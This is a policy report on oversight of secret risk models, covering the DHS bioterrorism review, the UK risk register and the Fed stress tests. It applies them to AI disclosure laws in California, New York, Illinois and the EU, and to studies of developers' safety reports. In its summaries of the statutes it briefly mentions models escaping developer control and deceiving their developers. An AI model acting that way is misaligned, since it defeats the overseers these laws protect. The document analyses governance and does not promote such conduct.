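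No law required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to follow the National Research Council panel's advice. In October 2008, DHS's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left DHS to decide which ones qualified. DHS said it had already put several into its 2008 assessment. Parnell and colleagues replied that nothing in that assessment would have changed the panel's findings.

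Two years later, the National Research Council's broader *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found little progress. It judged many of DHS's risk models, other than those for natural disasters, to be weak and "not on a trajectory to improve". It told DHS to document and validate its terrorism models better and have outside experts review them. The 2008 review had therefore found real faults but had not quickly changed how DHS worked. The public documents don't show whether it changed the government's biodefence spending, which the assessment was meant to guide.

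### The UK's National Security Risk Assessment

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment covers the emergencies that could hit the country, from floods to terrorist attacks, and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. The government keeps it classified and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

Before Covid-19, officials thought highly of the assessment. The peer who opened a House of Lords (2023) debate recalled a senior official saying that other governments regarded it as a "gold standard". It had listed a pandemic among the highest-priority risks, but officials expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000.

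The 2017 public register had also given a figure of up to 100 deaths for a new infectious disease, so secrecy alone doesn't explain this mistake. Outsiders could see the number but not the reasoning behind it. To check the number, an epidemiologist would have needed to know how easily the assessors thought the disease would spread and why they had considered only a small outbreak.

A House of Lords committee on risk planning, set up in October 2020, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) just over a year later. The committee's press notice, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks* (UK Parliament), criticises a strategy of "centralised and opaque" risk assessment. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted the government to abandon its "culture of secrecy" about the assessment and bring in outside specialists.

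The UK Government agreed with the spirit of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others. It also said it had already identified many of the same improvements through its own exercises and other reports, including one by the National Audit Office. That makes it hard to know how much the committee achieved, because the government may have said this to protect its reputation, or it may already have been planning the changes.

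The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out one of those other reviews in 2021 at the government's request and published its lessons in *Building Resilience* (2023). It recommended considering several scenarios for each risk, looking further ahead, studying how one emergency could set off another, and inviting more challenge from outside experts. The academy examined the method rather than the accuracy of particular estimates. A review like this can show that assessors should consider more than one kind of pandemic, but it may not catch a wrong estimate for one of them.

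The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had much stronger powers, since it could compel ministers and officials to provide documents and testimony. Its first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The assessors had relied too heavily on a single scenario, influenza, and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread. They had also neglected how risks were connected and who was most vulnerable to them, and their assessment had too little influence on the government's plans. The inquiry called for a wider range of scenarios, outside "red teams" to challenge official thinking, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

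By then the government had changed parts of the method. In its 2022 assessment it looked five years ahead instead of two for accidents and natural hazards, and the 2023 public register included more of the detail behind the classified version. The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026 with a new committee on national resilience. According to Hazards Forum (2026), the committee's report was due by 30 November.

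The inquiry and the Lords committee both already knew which disaster had happened. It is much easier to see in 2024 that a coronavirus deserved more attention in 2016 than to say in advance which of dozens of low estimates is wrong. The bioterrorism panel had no catastrophe to learn from, so its criticism of the mathematics was easier to prove than its criticism of the predictions. Reviewers of a secret AI risk model would be in the same position as the panel.

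### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs one on the largest banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

The Fed published each bank's results but kept most of the models behind them secret. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of the models until 2018. From 2019 it released more about certain equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models in full.

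*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) makes a serious mathematical argument for keeping stress-test models secret. If banks know the model, they can exploit its mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that a recession would wipe out 4% of a certain type of property loan, but the true figure is 8%. A bank that knows the prediction can put $10 billion into these loans. The test will show a loss of $400 million, but in a recession the bank would lose $800 million.

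A secret model prevents this but can make banks too cautious. Suppose lending to small firms would earn a bank $3 million and also benefit the economy. The bank thinks there is a 20% chance that the loans would make it fail the hidden model's test, which would cost it $20 million. The expected cost is $4 million, more than the bank would earn, so it doesn't lend, even if the loans are sound.

The regulator could make the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 10%, the expected cost would be $2 million and the bank would lend. But an easier test would also pass more banks that really are too risky. Leitner and Williams therefore find that disclosing part of the model may still be worthwhile, for example when a shortage of capital does relatively little harm and gaming is less harmful. An earlier version of the paper shows that under some conditions the best policy is to use a single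 cutoff to determine what the regulator discloses.

The same trade-off applies to a secret threshold for AI models. Developers could game a published threshold, but a developer that knew nothing about the threshold might remove skills that help people defend their networks, to be safe. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger for AI, and nobody has measured either.

Secrecy may also have hidden less from the banks than the Fed intended. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), by Paul Glasserman and Mukund Tangirala, compared the published results of several rounds. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, the losses the Fed projected in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore get a good idea of how it would rank in the next test from its last result, without seeing the model. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more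 varied scenarios, since such predictable results provide little new information.

Banks complained of the opposite problem, that their results changed too much from year to year. Both claims can be true. If three banks' projected losses rise from 2%, 4% and 6% one year to 3%, 6% and 9% the next, the two years' results are perfectly correlated, but every bank's projected losses have gone up by half. A bank may therefore be able to predict how it will rank against other banks but not how much capital it will need.

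A secret AI threshold could leak in a similar way. Suppose a developer has its own version of the government's test, and the government tells it whether each model is over the threshold. If a model scoring 45 is below and one scoring 60 is above, the developer knows the threshold lies between those scores, and every new model could narrow the range. The public would learn nothing from this unless the government published its decisions.

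### How the Fed came to publish its models

For years, critics had asked the Fed to disclose more. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argued that secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether the Fed's models were accurate, and used data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could lead banks to misallocate their resources. Hintze (2026) reports that the largest banks had long wanted more transparency, and that Randal Quarles had supported it while he ran supervision at the Fed from 2017 to 2021.

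A lawsuit that several business groups filed against the Fed in December 2024 achieved more than the criticism had. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* explains that the groups relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. They argued that the hidden models worked like rules because they helped set each bank's capital requirement. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes a statement in which the groups also claimed that flaws in the models had made credit more expensive and slowed job creation. They had an obvious interest in saying so, since lower capital requirements generally make banks more profitable.

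The court never had to decide whether they were right. On 23 May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case, and the Fed promised to disclose its models by 30 September, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. It released them for comment on 24 October, a few weeks late, after a vote of six to one. Michael Barr, the Fed's former head of supervision, voted against.

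In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress* (2025), a memo to the board, Federal Reserve staff asked it to seek comment on its stress test models and its guidelines for designing scenarios. In the formal notice, the Federal Reserve (2025) also proposed publishing the models every year and taking comments on changes to them. In *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Volkova quotes Michelle Bowman, the new head of supervision, criticising the old system for its limited transparency and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". Volkova also reports a concern that banks could now "game the result", the danger that Leitner and Williams describe.

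In February 2026 the Federal Reserve published the final scenarios for that year's bank stress test, along with the models, the data and its replies to comments. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the Fed changed several features of the scenarios in response to the comments and to newer financial data. It also kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that took account of public criticism. As of 6 February the permanent disclosure rules were still a proposal.

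This delay also meant that the 2026 test could not show much about gaming, because banks had little to gain from exploiting the models in a year when the result wouldn't change their requirements. Comparing banks' loans before and after disclosure would give better evidence of whether they had moved towards the types of loan whose losses the models underestimate.

### Who chose the reviewers and who had to answer them

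The reviews differed most in what the reviewers could see and in whether anyone had to respond to them.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they saw | What they could publish | Whether anyone had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism panel | National Research Council, with DHS funding | Secret report, briefings, contractor's staff | Unclassified report, after a DHS security check | No, but DHS did |
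| Lords committee | House of Lords | Evidence from officials and experts | Its full report | Yes, by convention |
| Engineering academy | The academy, at the government's request | The assessment method | A public account of its lessons | No |
| Covid-19 Inquiry | Prime minister appointed the chair | Documents and testimony it could compel | Its full reports | Expected, but not required by law |
| Comments on bank models | Nobody, since anyone could comment | Published models and data | Anything | Yes, the Fed must answer significant comments on a proposed rule |

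The bioterrorism panel probably had the best technical access to a secret model, but DHS could still decide which of the panel's recommendations to follow. The law required the Fed to respond to people who commented on its models, even though they had no security clearance or official status. An AI review would benefit from both technical access and a required response. For example, a government could let a cleared panel read the secret risk models and require the testing agency to answer each of the panel's recommendations in writing, with a classified annex where necessary.

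Someone has to commission a panel like this, and an agency that expects a bad review can choose not to. DHS deserves some credit for inviting its own critics, as does the UK government for inviting the academy. The Lords committee and the inquiry didn't need the assessors' permission, but the committee was set up during a catastrophe and the inquiry only after one.

The banks forced the Fed to act because they had a financial interest in disclosure and could afford to sue. AI developers may have less reason to sue, since some large technology companies have already seen the draft framework for the secret US review. A developer that knows the rules gains little from a lawsuit that would also reveal them to its competitors. This may be why a nonprofit, rather than a developer, sued for the framework.

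### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Banks produce far better evidence about their risks than AI developers do. They have recorded which borrowers repay, and how much they lose on those who don't, through several recessions. If a model predicts that 5% of 10,000 loans will default and 7% do, the bank has 200 more defaults than expected. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if the loans were independent, but loans tend to fail together in a recession, so the gap is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Even banks have data on only a few severe crises. Still, Kupiec could use figures from 2008 to study how models perform, while nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused with the help of AI.

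Mortgages also change more slowly than AI models. A mortgage from 2026 works much like one from 2016, so past losses help predict losses on new loans. AI models change too quickly for last year's incidents to be as good a guide. Bioterrorism is closer to AI in this respect, because past events are a weaker guide there too. Attacks have been very rare, and most of the numbers in the DHS model were expert judgements. Outsiders could find a wrong formula and a missing total, but there were too few attacks to check whether the experts' probabilities were right.

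The dangers of publishing a model also differ by field. A bank that learns the Fed's equations may take too many risks, while a detailed model of a biological attack could help a terrorist. The bioterrorism panel printed the faulty formula in full but illustrated the DHS results with made-up data, so readers could check the mathematics without learning which agents DHS considered most dangerous.

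## What developers must tell regulators, and what regulators can demand

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require AI developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models. All four require developers to report their conclusions, but only the EU's explicitly lets the regulator demand the tests behind them.

The three American laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that trains one and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear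 weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

This definition leaves out a lot of cybercrime. The ransomware groups in the earlier example direct their own attacks, and each attack does far less than $1 billion of damage. If a developer found that its model would triple the damage these groups do in a year, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the finding. Even a billion-dollar cyberattack might not count if people supervised the model throughout.

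### California's published summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and applies safeguards. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

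The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card that covers these points is enough. Frontier developers with lower revenues only have to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

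SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries. In the invented cyber test, where a model broke into 12 of 40 target systems, the developer could probably comply without giving either number. It wouldn't have to state how many attempts it allowed, how much elicitation it did, or how often the test misses a dangerous model.

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But the law doesn't assign any official to check redactions, and it doesn't give the state a right to read the full version on request.

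### The confidential filings on internal use

Developers often use a model inside the company before they release it, and some models never reach the public. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report until a developer makes a model available to others. Instead, every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's consent if it tells the office in writing.

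The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but the developer writes the framework and so largely decides how often to assess them.

The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. SB 53 requires the office to review reports of safety incidents, but not the summaries. The office's yearly public report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. The clause on sharing information with legislators and the federal government covers incident reports and reports from employees but not the summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone read them.

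An alarming test result would not usually count as an incident. The law defines four kinds of incident: theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes injury; loss of control of a model that causes injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If testing shows that a model can help build a weapon, the developer has to report this only in its summaries.

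SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing contract prohibited a developer from disclosing certain results, the developer could argue that it didn't have to include them in its filings to California. The secret US review could then reduce what both the state and the public learn.

### The penalty for a false statement

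SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Only large frontier developers face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

A $1 million penalty is small for a large company. One with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. By the condition for deterrence described earlier, if the state has a one in ten chance of discovering a false statement, the penalty deters only developers who would gain less than $100,000 from it. Exposure could also damage a developer's reputation or lead customers and investors to sue, so the fine isn't the only deterrent.

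Employees are the most likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who has read the transcripts can tell the attorney general that a published summary misrepresents them, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot discover from the summary alone.

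### New York's power to write new rules

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the filings.

New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles risks, while California's SB 53 only requires a description of its approach. This would make it a little easier for New York's attorney general to argue that a vague framework breaks the law. The RAISE Act does not use this wording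 for the summaries of test results.

The New York office has more control over the confidential filings on internal use. A developer needs the office's agreement to file on a schedule other than every three months, and the office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, so four false filings could bring penalties of up to $10 million in New York, compared with $4 million in California.

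To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement that names its main owners and three contacts. One contact must receive questions from the office, but the act doesn't explicitly require the company to answer them.

The office's strongest power is rulemaking. The act allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could require every transparency report to give the number of test set-ups, the number of attempts and the elicitation conditions. Developers might challenge a rule requiring transcripts, since the examples in the act are milder, such as information about what happened after an incident. A rule also takes time to adopt and applies to every developer, so it is a slow way to resolve doubts about a single filing.

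The act's secrecy clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use filed under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, and the general exemptions for trade secrets might protect the reports anyway.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

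The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including full versions of anything the developer redacted. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions.

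The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, so the auditor doesn't have to test a model. But the same section bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to compare the developer's published claims with its test results, while a less thorough one might only check that the developer published the right documents on time. The law leaves open which check it requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move towards making companies demonstrate that their safety processes work, which will be accurate only if auditors compare the claims with the results.

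The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the latter to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, which the developer must keep while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The law does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' notes from public records requests when they are "in the possession of" the state, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

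The other Illinois provisions resemble those of California and New York. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, as do its penalties. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates, as California's SB 53 already does, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel as an advance on California. Illinois goes further than California by letting protected employees take their concerns to the agency that receives the filings. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

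### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026 but still doesn't require an audit. After 1 January 2029, under AB 1405, only auditors registered with the Government Operations Agency may audit the AI controls needed to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't examine their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited activity at the developer during the previous 12 months.

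An earlier version also prohibited auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law prohibits individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit may be reluctant to write a harsh report, so the change weakens the law.

The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, which would help a regulator that obtained it. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If someone reports an auditor for misconduct, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. The agency could therefore see some of the evidence behind an audit, but only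 after a complaint about the auditor. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

The other law, SB 813, creates approved evaluators called independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations by January 2028, and they will report each year to the agency and the Legislature. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary.

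An early version of the bill might have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. If somebody sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which avoided the danger that a weak certificate would protect a developer in court as much as a strong one. Certification could still help a developer win customers, but a developer with an embarrassing test result can choose not to seek it.

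### The European Union's power to investigate

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out detailed steps for doing so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

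A developer that follows the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could change that judgement. It must also describe how the developer ran and scored its tests and elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

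Five samples will probably reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. If the model refused to cooperate in 40% of the 400 attempts in the invented cyber test, its score would understate its ability, and five random transcripts would have a 92% chance of including at least one refusal. If a broken tool had spoiled 5% of the attempts, five random transcripts would have only a 23% chance of including a spoiled attempt.

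The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may see less than it does in California, because developers who follow the code have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the Act. If these are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the source code, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can then require the developer, under Article 93, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

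A developer that refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. With the same one in ten chance of detection, that fine would deter misreporting worth up to $60 million to the company, which is 600 times the amount for California's penalty.

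These powers have practical limits. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the model may be in use long before an investigation ends. The Commission also needs people who can judge the tests. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it model and test for risks including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is much less than AISI's yearly budget, though the Commission also has its own staff. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its demands for information, so the public may not know when it is using its powers.

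### A filing of "no significant increase in risk"

Suppose a developer's previous model broke into 10 of the 40 target systems by itself, and its new model breaks into 12. One of the company's experts thinks the result understates the new model's ability because the test stopped each attempt after an hour. The developer overrules the expert and files a single sentence with every regulator, saying that the model poses "no significant increase in risk".

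A regulator should ask what the developer compared the model with. A rise from 10 systems to 12 is a 20% increase, and with only 40 systems tested, it could easily be due to chance. But if five models in a row each improved by 20%, the last would break into about 25 systems. The developer could truthfully have called each increase statistically insignificant, even though the number of systems broken into had grown to two and a half times what it was at the start.

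Each regulator could ask about this, but they differ in what they can do if the developer refuses to answer.

| Regulator | A question it could ask next | Whether it can compel an answer |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Which earlier model did you compare this one with? | SB 53 gives it no power to do so |
| New York's new office | How many systems did each model break into? | Not explicitly, but it could adopt a rule requiring such figures in future reports |
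| Illinois's emergency management agency | Did the auditor compare your statement with the test results? | From 2028 it can demand the audit report, but with the developer's redactions |
| A state attorney general | Which records support your statement? | Generally yes, in an investigation or lawsuit |
| European Commission | What were the full results, the time limits and the experts' objections? | Yes, with fines for refusing or misleading it, and it can also test the model |

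The attorneys general have the strongest powers of the American officials, because other state laws generally let them demand documents in an investigation, and a lawsuit would give them further access. But they need some reason to investigate, which the sentence doesn't provide and the overruled expert could. California and Illinois law would protect an expert who contacted the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger, or that the company had broken the law.

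Even with all the records, an attorney general might lose. "Significant" is a matter of judgement, and the developer could say it acted in good faith and reasonably attributed a difference of two systems to chance. The case would be much stronger if the developer's own framework had set the threshold at 11 systems, because the developer would then have broken a published commitment, which is a violation in all three states. A developer can reduce this legal risk by leaving numbers out of its framework.

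### Whether a disclosure duty is worth having

Supporters of disclosure laws can argue that they achieve a lot with few drawbacks. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, but the California Legislature complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty prevents a developer from dropping the practice when the results are bad. It also produces a dated statement that investigators can later compare with the company's records, and staff may be less willing to approve an exaggerated claim if it could lead to a lawsuit. Because a summary contains no instructions for an attack, the state can receive it with little risk from a leak.

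Critics can reply that a regulator who can't test a statement learns little from it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment, though different principles might have produced a more favourable result. A penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late for the victims, and the analysis asks whether a law centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks.

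The laws may also encourage vagueness. A specific result, such as 12 out of 40, is easier to disprove than a claim of "no significant increase", so if both carry the same penalty for a false statement, the careful developer who reports the figure takes the greater legal risk. New York could correct this with a rule requiring figures. California would probably need to amend SB 53, because the state's emergency office has no similar power to add to what the reports must include.

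The case for disclosure therefore depends on how likely someone outside the company is to eventually see the evidence. An employee might report it, an Illinois auditor might find it, or the Commission might demand it, and each possibility makes a false statement in California riskier. The duty to disclose seems worth having for that reason, but officials shouldn't treat an unchecked filing as evidence of safety.

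California could make checking possible by giving a state body the right to read the unredacted documents that developers already have to keep. The main objections are that the state would need staff who can interpret the tests and that a government archive of developers' secrets would attract hackers. Inspectors could avoid creating an archive by reading the documents at the developer's offices, as auditors in Illinois may have to do.

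## Studies of developers' published test reports

Few outsiders can demand a developer's records, but several groups of researchers have systematically reviewed the reports that developers publish. Most of these groups scored each report against a list of criteria. The scores mainly measure how much a developer wrote down. A low score can show that a report lacks the evidence for its conclusion, but not that the model is dangerous.

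### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Developers compare their test results with thresholds they set in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and makes decisions about them. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the company's approach is exemplary. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

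The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which makes it hard to judge whether a threshold is in the right place.

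The scores are low partly because the criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. The ranking also depends on the weights. If decision-making counted half as much as each other group of criteria, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had also helped write the framework of third-placed G42. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

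A company may break the promises in its framework or do more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Frameworks also change. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for test reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and set 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The criteria cover the threat, how the testers built and marked the test, elicitation, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for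 each it partly meets.

A developer gets credit only for information in the report itself. Human scores that a test's creators published in their own paper don't count unless the developer repeats them. The developer's score may therefore understate what a reader could learn by following the references.

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately. The three authors then settled disagreements together, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so nobody independent of the standard did the scoring.

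The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met by at least one of the three reports, including eight met in full, so developers were leaving out kinds of detail that a competitor had published.

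These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so other developers' reports at the time were probably worse. Reporting may have improved since, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that it was already becoming more detailed. Reed and colleagues also scored only benchmarks. STREAM doesn't cover two kinds of test that could be a developer's best evidence: attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

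### Whether the results support the conclusion

A developer can describe its tests well and still draw a conclusion that the tests don't support. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, looked for this problem in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that models often seemed to perform well on dangerous-capability tests, but the companies usually didn't explain why the results showed that a model was safe, especially for biological and cyber threats. He also thought that the companies were underestimating their models' capabilities because of weak elicitation, and disclosing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

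This is one critic's reading, without the multiple coders that the other studies used, so its value depends on the individual examples. One example comes from a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, but the post objects that Anthropic seemed to have drawn out too little of the model's ability in at least one of the tests.

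The developers later changed their claims about biology. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their strongest models might be able to help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They argued that they could release these models because safeguards would block dangerous answers and security would prevent theft of the model weights.

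A reader needs different evidence to judge this argument. If the developer already accepts that the model may be dangerous, a low score on a biology test matters less than how long skilled testers spent trying to get past the safeguards and how often they succeeded. STREAM covers which safeguards were active during a test, but it was designed for tests of what a model can do, so a report could score well on it and give little information about whether the safeguards work.

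### Broader indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than safety, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on its users. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41.

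Part of the fall may have come from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added new companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The overall scores depend little on dangerous-capability tests. Only five of the 100 indicators are in the group on risks, so a company could fail all five and still score 95. One of the five is whether the company discloses the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. A company may have good reasons to withhold these for a weapons-related test, so a zero on this indicator can be a sign of caution.

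The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and gives a separate grade for risk assessment. The institute collected system cards, research papers and benchmark results for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and five also answered a survey. Seven experts graded the companies, each deciding how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

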